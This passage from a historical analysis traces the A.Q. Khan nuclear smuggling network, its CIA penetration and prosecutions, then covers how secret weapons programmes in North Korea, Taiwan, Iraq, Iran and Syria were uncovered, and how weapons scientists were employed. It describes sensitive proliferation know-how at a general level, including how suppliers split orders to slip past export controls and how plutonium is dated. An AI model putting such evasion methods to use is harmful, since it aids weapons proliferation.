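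Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was recalling events from up to thirty years earlier and was partly guessing. In the passage Rediff (2005) quotes, he introduces the American motive with "I think". He also said the BVD had asked his ministry not to act, so he may have heard about the CIA's wishes from Dutch officials.

The dates don't match either. Laufer puts the two American requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and a December 2004 *New York Times* report gave roughly the same dates, according to the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. By then Khan lived in Pakistan, so the Dutch could have arrested him only on a visit. Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* says the US State Department declined to discuss "events long in the past". Khan's Dutch criminal file might have helped, but it has been missing since at least 2005, and archive inspectors think the courts probably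 destroyed it under their normal rules.

The CIA probably asked the Dutch at least once to leave Khan alone. It is much less certain that the agency did so in 1975, when an arrest would have kept him and his blueprints in the Netherlands.

A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. The conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors dropped the case, partly because they could not serve him one in Pakistan. But Khan continued to visit the Netherlands in the 1990s, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, and Stop Wapenhandel reports that the head of the BVD approved at least one visit. If so, Dutch officials could have handed him a summons there.

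VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) reports that Dutch ministers had concealed from parliament since 1979 that Khan took much more advanced technology than the public believed.

### From buying to selling

Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, using the P-1, a centrifuge Khan had adapted from a German design. He got most of the parts from Urenco's suppliers. In *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a Carnegie Council talk about his book on Khan, the BBC journalist Gordon Corera explains that Khan's buyers took the drawings to European businessmen and asked for a price. If a supplier asked for $1,000, the buyers might offer $1,500, which encouraged him to keep quiet. *The Unmaking of a Nuclear Smuggler* (Hibbs, 2006) reports that one supplier, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, worked with the network for more than 25 years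 before a court convicted him in 2005.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also replacing its P-1 centrifuges with the P-2, which has a steel rotor instead of an aluminium one and spins faster. This left Khan with old machines to sell as well as the extra parts. He also had drawings to go with them and suppliers who wanted more business.

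Iran was the first major customer. In 1987 members of the network met Iranian officials in a Dubai hotel and sold them centrifuge designs for about $3 million, according to the Carnegie Council talk. Khan wasn't there and received less than a quarter of the money, and Corera thinks European businessmen largely drove the deal. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the designs and came back around 1993 for complete machines. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, put the first deliveries at 500 P-1 centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's own plant.

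Those 500 machines could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. They were probably more useful to Iran as samples to copy. By February 2003 Iran had built a hall at Natanz with room for about 50,000 centrifuges, and a visiting British inspector who had worked at Urenco recognised the centrifuge design down to the millimetre.

North Korea exchanged missile technology for help with enrichment, and outsiders don't know how much help it got. Albright and Hinderstein saw strong evidence only that it had received designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers. But Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* quotes an American intelligence official as saying that Khan had shipped "the whole package" in bulk. Khan made at least 13 trips to North Korea, which supports the idea of a serious deal, but he was also buying missiles there.

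Libya wanted a complete centrifuge plant. It received 20 assembled P-1s in 1997 and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it received two demonstration P-2s and ordered another 10,000, or about a million parts at roughly a hundred per machine. The finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year, and Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya might have assembled it in four or five years. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied plans for a Chinese warhead weighing about 500 kg. Laufer reports that Khan received more than $100 million from his sales to Libya.

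Not every country Khan approached bought from him. Khan offered Iraq centrifuges and a bomb design in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected an American sting and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that they had received nothing.

### Why the controls missed it

Material accountancy could not detect a trade in centrifuge rotors and blueprints, because neither contains uranium or plutonium. Pakistan was outside the NPT, so IAEA inspectors had no right to visit Khan's laboratory. Iran and Libya had joined the treaty, but they hid their centrifuge work from the agency. Iran did much of its early research at the Kalaye Electric Company, a front company in the suburbs of Tehran.

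The network also traded some nuclear material. In 2001 Libya obtained 1.87 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, from either Pakistan or North Korea. If this was natural uranium, it contained about 9 kg of U-235, far less than a significant quantity. It was suitable for testing a small pilot plant. Even a perfect count of this uranium would have given a poor idea of what Libya was planning.

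Export controls covered many of the goods, but the network divided the work so that few companies or licensing offices saw more than a small part of it. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised the sales and handled the money. Albright and Hinderstein describe the arrangements for Libya.

| Place | Contribution to the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium centrifuge parts |
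| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets |
| South Africa | Equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges and remove it |
| Spain and Italy | Much of the equipment for a workshop where Libya could make its own parts |
| Dubai | Repackaging and onward shipment |

The Malaysian factory belonged to SCOPE, a company that signed a $13 million contract with Tahir in December 2001 for 25,000 parts. Its representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export controls. Turkey and South Africa were members, which helped the network because firms there could buy from other member countries with hardly any checks on the end use. Most of the goods found in Libya had passed through Dubai's free zone, where customs checks were minimal.

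### The Tinner family

By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. The best-known informants were a Swiss family of engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. Friedrich had known and supplied Khan since the early 1970s.

Much of what the public knows about their recruitment comes from *Fallout* (2011), a book by the journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz. The physicist Zia Mian summarises it in *The Low Politics of Nonproliferation*, a review for the Arms Control Association. By his account, Urs was in debt and working three jobs in 1999 when his father offered him work with Khan in Dubai. Soon afterwards, a CIA officer nicknamed "Mad Dog" began paying him $500 or $1,000 at a time for information. *Peddling armageddon*, WHYY's introduction to an interview with Frantz, says that the officer used drinks, dinners and blackmail.

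The CIA began paying Friedrich and Marco in December 2002. The family handed over invoices, shipping records, plans for at least three kinds of centrifuge and blueprints for two nuclear weapons. They also sold the CIA two P-2 centrifuges for half a million dollars. Collins and Frantz think the total cost may have been several million dollars, far less than Libya's bill.

Mad Dog is evidently James Lawler, who has described in interviews how he got the nickname. Indian press reports call him a former head of the CIA's counter-proliferation division, but the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas calls him chief of the team that took down the Khan network. Lawler has said the CIA also used technical sabotage, according to Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). Gulf News' *Deception secrets of Pakistan's A Q Khan*, another review of *Fallout*, says Urs and Marco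 sabotaged computer programs and planted bugs in calibration equipment.

These accounts of sabotage agree, but they are not independent, because Collins and Frantz interviewed Mad Dog for their book. It is also unclear how much difference the sabotage made, since Libya gave up before finishing the plant.

There is better evidence that Urs was an informant. As early as 2005, the German magazine *Focus* reported that investigators had found documents in his files that "only make sense if they were written for an intelligence service", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006).

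Urs Tinner may not have been the only informant in the network. A Libyan source told Time that CIA officers had played the Libyans a recording of a 1997 meeting in Casablanca between Khan, Tahir and two Libyan officials. The source suspected that Tahir had worn a microphone. That is one person's theory, but if the recording exists, someone made it before the CIA began paying Tinner.

### The BBC China

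Shipments from the Malaysian factory began in December 2002. By August 2003, four had probably left for Dubai on their way to Libya. Urs Tinner, a CIA informant, allegedly oversaw production of the parts at the factory.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence tracked another consignment onto the *BBC China*, a German ship sailing for Libya. German and Italian authorities helped divert the ship to Taranto, Italy, where searchers removed containers holding parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that the CIA timed the seizure so that Tinner could slip out of Malaysia with his personnel file and a hard disk full of drawings.

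The intelligence services missed at least one container of centrifuge parts made in Turkey. It reached Libya in March 2004, when Libya was already cooperating, and Muammar Gaddafi himself reported its arrival. The CIA's known informant was at the Malaysian factory, which may be why the agency knew less about the Turkish shipment.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Lawler recalls that Libyan officials fell silent when they saw the evidence from the ship and then said, "By Allah, you're right." In Rediff's summary of his account, the seized material forced Gaddafi to admit to the programme.

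It is probably too strong to say that the evidence from the ship forced Libya to give up its nuclear programme. Gaddafi wanted American investment and an end to Libya's isolation, and his officials were already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. Corera told the Carnegie Council that Libya gave up the programme "for its own reasons", and calls this a lucky break for the agencies. But he also says the Libyans were reluctant to admit everything even when American and British inspectors were in the country. The evidence from the ship seems to have mattered most at that stage, because it made lying much harder.

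### Khan's confession

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had already tried to restrain Khan by removing him from his laboratory in March 2001, partly because of the suspected sales. The network kept operating, and Tahir signed the Malaysian contract nine months later.

In 2003 CIA director George Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him details of Khan's activities. Early the next year US secretary of state Colin Powell told Musharraf by telephone that the United States was about to go public. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest.

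Khan said in his confession that he had acted without the government's authority, but many experts doubted this. Lawler says Khan had Pakistani generals on his payroll, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). Corera thinks the government's role varied from deal to deal. He thinks Pakistani officials had a pretty good idea of the exchange with North Korea, while the sales to Libya were much more of a private business.

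Pakistan let the IAEA submit written questions for Khan, who died in 2021, but refused to let any foreign investigator interview him.

### The prosecutions

Few members of the network spent long in prison. A supplier could say he thought his parts were for an oil company, and prosecutors had to prove otherwise, which often required intelligence reports that the agencies did not want to share. Corera said in 2006 that businessmen convicted of earlier dealings with Khan had typically received a year or two, although a single contract could be worth millions of dollars.

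Suspects also had time to destroy evidence. Arms Control Wonk reports that after Libya's announcement, two accused middlemen in South Africa, Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer, exchanged text messages, one of which read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended sentence. In Germany, the first trial of Gotthard Lerch, an engineer accused of helping Libya, collapsed in 2006. A second court convicted him in 2008 and sentenced him to five and a half years. Pakistan detained many people but had prosecuted none of them as of early 2005.

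The Tinners' case was the strangest because the main suspects had worked for the CIA. Swiss police seized 1.9 tonnes of paper and 1.3 terabytes of data from the family. Under American pressure, the Swiss government destroyed nearly all of it, while the CIA kept a copy. Kurt Senn, who had led the police investigation, said afterwards, "I thought I lived in a democracy." The government said it destroyed the files because they included nuclear weapon designs, which was a serious concern, but the destruction also removed evidence about the CIA's work.

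In December 2010 a Swiss magistrate nevertheless recommended charges against all three. They were convicted in 2012 under a plea agreement, and none of them had to go back to prison.

### Did the CIA wait too long?

Tenet considered the operation a triumph. "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms," he said in 2004, according to Time. He also said the CIA had moved against the Libyan shipment at the "optimal moment".

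Collins and Frantz admire how the CIA got into the network, but they think it acted only just in time for Libya and far too late for everyone else. Frantz argued in Ideastream Public Media's *The 'Fallout' Of The CIA's Race To Get Khan* (2011) that an arrest in the 1970s would have stopped Khan "in his tracks". They attribute the delay partly to bureaucracy, since the CIA always said it needed more information and more time, and it stayed in charge as long as the job was to gather information.

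Frantz's case is strong for 1975, if the Dutch had the chance to arrest Khan before he left. Losing him, his drawings and his list of suppliers would have delayed Pakistan, probably by years. But it would not necessarily have stopped Pakistan, whose agents were already ordering centrifuge components in Europe that August. Pakistan's atomic energy commission, which was separate from Khan's organisation, later developed the country's first weapons. And nobody could have known in 1975 that Khan would later sell to Iran.

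In the 1980s, the United States knew a lot about Pakistan's bomb, but it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. American law allowed aid to continue only if the administration certified every year that Pakistan had no bomb, and the administration kept certifying this after it had become hard to believe. Meanwhile, Western agencies were watching what Khan bought and failed to notice that he had begun to sell. They suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s, but Albright and Hinderstein say little was done about it.

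The choice between watching and acting was clearest from 2000 to 2003, when the agencies knew about the Libyan deal and let it continue. They had good reasons to wait. Closing one of the network's workshops would have warned those in other countries. Khan was also a national hero in Pakistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help again after the attacks of September 2001. British and American officials considered blowing up factories in Malaysia but decided against it.

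According to The Tribune's *Not confronting AQ Khan head on was a mistake*, another former CIA officer, John Kiriakou, has given a further reason, which is that Saudi Arabia asked the United States to leave Khan alone. His claim seems to be second-hand, because he worked mainly on counterterrorism and refers to a colleague who dealt with Khan.

Waiting also allowed more designs to spread. During those years Libya received the warhead plans, and from 2002 members of the network in Dubai were copying centrifuge designs onto CDs. Digital designs are harder to recover than the centrifuges Libya could hand over, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a file.

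Tenet's claim is therefore fair for Libya, where spies and informants ended a programme that inspectors had not found. It is much too generous for the whole network, because Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought. There may also have been a fourth buyer. Towards the end, the agencies overheard Khan's associates saying he had found another customer, and as of 2006 the agencies still weren't sure who it was.

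## How secret weapons programmes were discovered

Libya's programme was discovered mainly through spies and informants. North Korea's is the best example of discovery through measurement, because in 1992 inspectors analysed specks of plutonium and found that its government had lied.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed full inspections until 1992. That May, it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once at its Yongbyon plant, in spring 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how the agency tested this account.

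Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers had handled freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories measured the americium-241 in the smears. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241, with half of it decaying in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so new plutonium starts with almost none and builds it up at a known rate. The ratio of the two isotopes therefore gives the plutonium's age:

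years since purification = 14.3 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241) ÷ ln 2

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. It does not depend on how much plutonium there is, so a speck is enough. If North Korea had told the truth, all the smears should have given roughly the same date. Instead, they pointed to separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test used plutonium-240, whose share of the plutonium grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. If the separated plutonium and the leftover waste came from the same fuel, the plutonium in both should have contained the same share. The shares differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel rods.

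North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box results.

The isotopes showed when North Korea had purified plutonium, but not how much. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said only that there might be more plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The amount would be a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Albright, who also used information from intelligence agencies, put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to guess too low.

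The waste could have settled the question. American satellite photographs, taken over many years, showed what looked like two waste sites that North Korea had since disguised. One was a two-storey building whose lower floor was now hidden behind banked-up earth. Inspectors who visited it in September 1992, before they received this information, saw what appeared to be an ordinary one-storey building. When they asked to go back and look under the floor, North Korea refused, partly because the request relied on intelligence from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, but it suspended the decision in June.

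The inspectors lost another chance in 1994. They wanted to take a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the reactor to check whether the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the reactor too quickly for them to do this, using a machine that Western intelligence reportedly hadn't known about.

Measurements gave inspectors the first firm evidence that North Korea had lied, and they got it without watching any North Korean scientists. But American intelligence had found the reactor in the 1980s, and the inspectors could take dust samples only because North Korea let them in. North Korea had disguised the waste sites shortly before they came, so it seems to have expected them to look at buildings but not to analyse dust. Other governments have since had the chance to learn from this mistake.

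### Taiwan, 1988

Inspectors suspected Taiwan for more than ten years but could not settle the question. The programme relied on a safeguarded research reactor from Canada, and officials always had a civilian explanation. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes secret American protests in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan promised each time to behave, and its premier complained that the United States was treating it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". According to the Carnegie Endowment, in January 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found an exit port at the reactor's fuel pond that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide. The port could have been used to remove fuel for secret reprocessing.

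The CIA meanwhile looked for a source inside the programme. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's CNN interview with the nuclear engineer Chang Hsien-yi, gives Chang's account. In 1969 or 1970, while Chang was training in Tennessee, a man phoned and invited him to lunch, saying he worked for a company interested in nuclear power. Chang said no, and realised only years later that the caller was from the CIA. The agency tried again in 1980 and gave him a lie-detector test. He became an informant in 1984.

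Chang rose to deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute. Every few months he met a CIA officer at a safe house in Taipei, where he confirmed what the agency had heard elsewhere and described recent projects. He also photographed documents. He says he helped because he thought a Taiwanese bomb might provoke China to attack.

In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Soon afterwards American officials visited the institute and discovered a hot cell, a shielded room for handling intensely radioactive material. Burr reports that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor.

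David Albright, who later co-wrote a book on the programme, told CNN that Chang had given the United States "heavy evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny". Such detailed evidence can also reveal who supplied it, which is presumably one reason the CIA moved him out before the confrontation. The programme ended partly because of this evidence, but also because Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and its president had just died, leaving a successor whom Washington could press to cooperate.

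### Iraq, 1991

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year before the 1991 Gulf War. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says the buildings they checked occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraq was developing a way to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that the agency then had no procedures for finding a wholly undeclared programme. It could in principle have demanded a special inspection, but it did not know where to look.

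Iraq was using calutrons, machines that send a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of U-235 slightly more than that of the heavier U-238, so the two land in different places. The Americans had used calutrons in the Second World War but abandoned them as inefficient, and most experts assumed nobody would go back to them. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams after the 1991 Gulf War, call this a major intelligence error in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

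Davis and Kay estimated that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers took part in Iraq's programme, yet apparently none of them had alerted foreign governments to the calutrons. Export controls didn't help either, because Iraq ordered the calutrons' huge iron magnet cores from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council's Resolution 687 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. Iraq said that Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was a transformer factory, but the inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. During their visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on an enormous calutron project. Veterans of the American wartime calutrons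 then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which turned out to be magnets.

The second team set out to find the discs. On 28 June it arrived unannounced at a military camp and was refused entry, but some of its members climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove 30 km around the camp to photograph the convoy, and Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

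Iraq still denied that it had been designing a bomb. In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found reports on a weapon design, along with the programme's payrolls and personnel records. They hid papers and computer disks in their clothes, and the Iraqis held the inspectors in a car park for four days. Iraq conceded in October that it had carried out weapons research.

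### Hussein Kamel's defection

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq's government promptly invited the IAEA to Baghdad, saying that Kamel had ordered officials to hide information (UN Security Council, 1995). It revealed that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from the HEU in its reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. Iraqi officials also directed the agency to a hoard of documents, including almost a million pages about nuclear weapons, on a farm they said belonged to Kamel's family (UN Security Council, 1995).

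Iraq told the IAEA about the crash programme before UN officials met Kamel in Amman on 22 August. His defection may therefore have been more useful than his testimony. Iraq could not know what he would say and probably thought it safer to confess first.

UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the UN inspectors' record of the three-hour meeting, shows how mixed such testimony can be. Kamel confirmed that Iraq had developed centrifuges at Rashdiya, a site it had kept out of its declarations. But he denied that the crash programme had existed, even though Iraq had just admitted it. He said that only the blueprints remained, on microfiche. He also said that nuclear work had stopped, which American investigators confirmed nine years later.

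Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen sent by the regime killed him within days. Any Iraqi scientist whom inspectors later asked for a private interview would have known this.

### Interviewing scientists

Inspectors can learn things from interviews that they cannot learn from samples, such as who gave an order or why a project ended. They can question colleagues separately about the same work and compare their answers with each other and with the documents. They can also judge the competence of the people they interview. Davis and Kay spoke at length with Iraq's calutron engineers and concluded that the engineers had asked the right questions and answered them.

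The usual obstacle to candid interviews is the minder, a government official who sits in. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 demanded that Iraq let inspectors interview anyone they chose in private, inside or outside the country, and allowed inspectors to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. The idea was that a scientist would speak freely once his family was safe. But an Iraqi scientist might have dozens of relatives, and taking his wife and children abroad would leave the rest in Iraq.

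Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, led the UN team looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in Iraq. He said his inspectors would not act as a defection agency. By 7 March 2003 they had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Some of the others wanted a witness or a tape recorder, perhaps to prove to their own government what they had said. The inspectors had interviewed nobody abroad when the American-led invasion began later that month.

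Iraqi scientists kept saying that there was no nuclear weapons programme. They were telling the truth on the main point, but many American officials did not believe them. Engineers said, for example, that some imported aluminium tubes were for artillery rockets. The IAEA came to think this was probably right, but the CIA maintained that the tubes were for centrifuges. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of investigators, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

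The disbelief was understandable, because Iraq had changed its story at least four times in 1991, each time admitting only what inspectors had found or were about to find. Some scientists were also still hiding things. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge project, had buried blueprints and parts in his garden and handed them over only after the invasion.

More generally, a denial is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks a secret programme is as likely as not, and that 95% of scientists would deny it if it existed and all of them would if it didn't. One denial then lowers the probability from 50% to about 49%. Twenty independent denials would lower it to 26%, but denials are not independent when the scientists answer to the same government and have the same minders in the room.

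Physical evidence could show much better than interviews whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign that it had. The agency had relied on visits, samples and documents as well as interviews, and it was right. Those who disagreed mistakenly treated the scientists' denials and their reluctance to be interviewed as further signs of guilt, when an innocent scientist in Saddam Hussein's Iraq would have behaved in much the same way.

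Inspectors had these powers in Iraq only because the Security Council imposed them after Iraq lost a war. Neither an ordinary safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol lets the IAEA summon a particular person. In most countries the government decides who answers inspectors' questions. Iran, for example, never let the IAEA interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the agency suspected of leading the country's weapons research.

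### Natanz, 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Many accounts still credit the group with discovering Natanz.

Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) makes a good case that American intelligence found the site before the NCRI did. In December 2002, the nuclear journalist Mark Hibbs reported that satellite images and information about Iran's purchases had made American analysts increasingly suspicious of Natanz and a second site over about a year. The United States had given the IAEA the exact coordinates of both sites about six months before his report. Hibbs relied on unnamed officials, but the IAEA's director general confirmed the timing.

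Someone may then have leaked the information to the opposition group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that it came from Israeli intelligence. The group also made an important mistake when it said Natanz was a plant for making reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* describes how the institute used the group's information to find the sites and buy commercial satellite images of them. The institute judged from the shape of the buildings that Natanz was more likely a centrifuge plant.

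The press conference still mattered because it made a secret suspicion public. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003, when inspectors first visited. The inspectors also asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which the opposition group had named as another nuclear site. Iran didn't allow this until August and renovated the building first, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

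### Syria, 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour on 6 September 2007. American officials said in April 2008 that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. They had seen the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was, because Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind false walls and a false roof.

Photographs taken inside a building in Syria identified it as a nuclear reactor. Israeli agents reportedly copied them from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was travelling in Europe. Material accountancy could not have found the reactor, because Syria had not declared it and apparently had not yet loaded any fuel.

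No one told the IAEA about the Syrian building until after it had been destroyed. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and built something else there. They still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli missiles. The agency thought that unlikely, and in 2011 it concluded that the building had very probably been a reactor.

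### Comparing the methods

In four of the six cases in the table below, the first firm evidence came from one person, if the photographs from the Syrian official's computer count. Intelligence officers had to recruit that person, receive him as a defector or steal from him. Only North Korea's lie was discovered through measurement.

But the methods worked together, so crediting each discovery to one of them is a simplification. A person often told inspectors where to look, and the inspectors then found physical proof that a government could not easily explain away. In North Korea, by contrast, the sample results gave the IAEA grounds to act on the satellite photographs. Physical checks also protect inspectors from bad tips. When the UN officials met Kamel, they showed him a document about Iraq's programme that they had received by fax, and they all agreed it was fake.

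As with thefts of material, the table can include only the programmes that somebody discovered. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. Outsiders had suspected the programme for years, but the public learned the number of bombs only when the country's president announced it in 1993. Intelligence agencies also hide how they learn about programmes, as the Natanz case shows, so public accounts may credit the wrong source.

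Counting discoveries probably understates the value of measurement in particular, because it leaves out what measurement deters. Iraq had safeguarded HEU in its reactor fuel throughout the 1980s. It still put much of a programme estimated at $5 billion to $10 billion into making its own HEU, and turned to the safeguarded material only when it was about to fight a war. The inspectors' regular counts may well have been one reason. If so, accountancy helped push Iraq into building a large secret industry that others then had to find.

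| Programme | First firm evidence | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1988 | Human source inside the institute | American visit to the hot cell |
| Iraq, 1991 | Defecting engineer, with reconnaissance images | Inspectors' photographs, seized documents, Iraq's admissions |
| North Korea, 1992 | Measurement of plutonium samples | None, as North Korea refused access |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | Satellite images and intelligence on purchases | Iran's admission and an IAEA visit |
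| Libya, 2003 | Informants in the Khan network | Seized cargo and Libya's admission |
| Syria, 2007 | Photographs reportedly stolen from an official | Uranium particles in IAEA samples |

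## Employing, restricting and excluding nuclear experts

After the 1991 war, inspectors destroyed Iraq's remaining enrichment equipment and removed its HEU, but thousands of Iraqi scientists and engineers still knew how to do the work. Israel has killed nuclear experts in Iran, but most governments have preferred to give experts other jobs, forbid them to share what they know, or keep foreigners from learning it.

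### Skill that drawings do not convey

Tacit knowledge is skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of Edinburgh University argued that building nuclear weapons depends on skill of this kind. If the designers die without training successors, their skill is lost, and a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work. A world that gave up nuclear weapons could therefore gradually lose the ability to make them.

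Part of their evidence is how long it took to copy the first plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's description of it by June 1945 but took four years to test their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had spent on the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. But both countries also had to build a plutonium industry. The Soviet Union tested its bomb within about three months of having enough plutonium, so a lack of design skill cannot have delayed the test by much.

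Designing a bomb may also take less experience than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in the magazine Nautilus, describes how Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources in the 1960s. They had a credible design in about three years, but they never had to build it.

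Tacit knowledge seems to matter more for building equipment than for designing it. Even with Khan's designs, Iran struggled to build centrifuges and had to buy complete ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people who took short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Losing tacit knowledge would therefore hinder a state that has to build an enrichment plant much more than it would hinder a terrorist with stolen HEU.

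### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists worked at its institutes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, according to estimates in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Many soon lost their jobs or much of their pay. *Reappraising Nuclear Security Strategy* (Lee, 2006) recounts that the director of Chelyabinsk-70 killed himself in 1996, allegedly because the laboratory had been unable to pay its staff for more than five months.

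In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay weapons scientists for civilian research. Its founding agreement, which the US National Academies quote, gave priority to people with "knowledge and skills related to weapons of mass destruction or missile delivery systems".

Scientists who wanted a grant wrote a proposal, perhaps for a cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer. Their own government had to approve it and certify their weapons experience. If they wanted American money, US officials then checked that the project was good science and would not help a weapons programme. The officials rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also recommended against any team in which fewer than half the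 scientists were senior weapons experts. The centre paid participants directly into their personal bank accounts.

A senior scientist on a grant received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. But few worked on the grants all year. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total, took part in American-funded projects at the ISTC and a sister centre in Kiev. Three quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the projects. The ISTC reported that it paid 25,857 people $39 million in 2002, or about $1,500 each. By the end of 2017, according to its *Fact Sheets*, it had paid more than 76,000 scientists $569 million in grants, or about $7,500 each.

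American officials knew little about what the scientists did for the rest of the year. According to the National Academies, congressional auditors had already noted in 1995 that most recipients still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending some of their time on weapons. Work on Russian warheads was awkward for the donors, but it did not defeat the main purpose of the grants, which was to keep scientists at institutes such as Chelyabinsk-70 from designing warheads for countries such as Iran.

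### Did the grants keep anyone at home?

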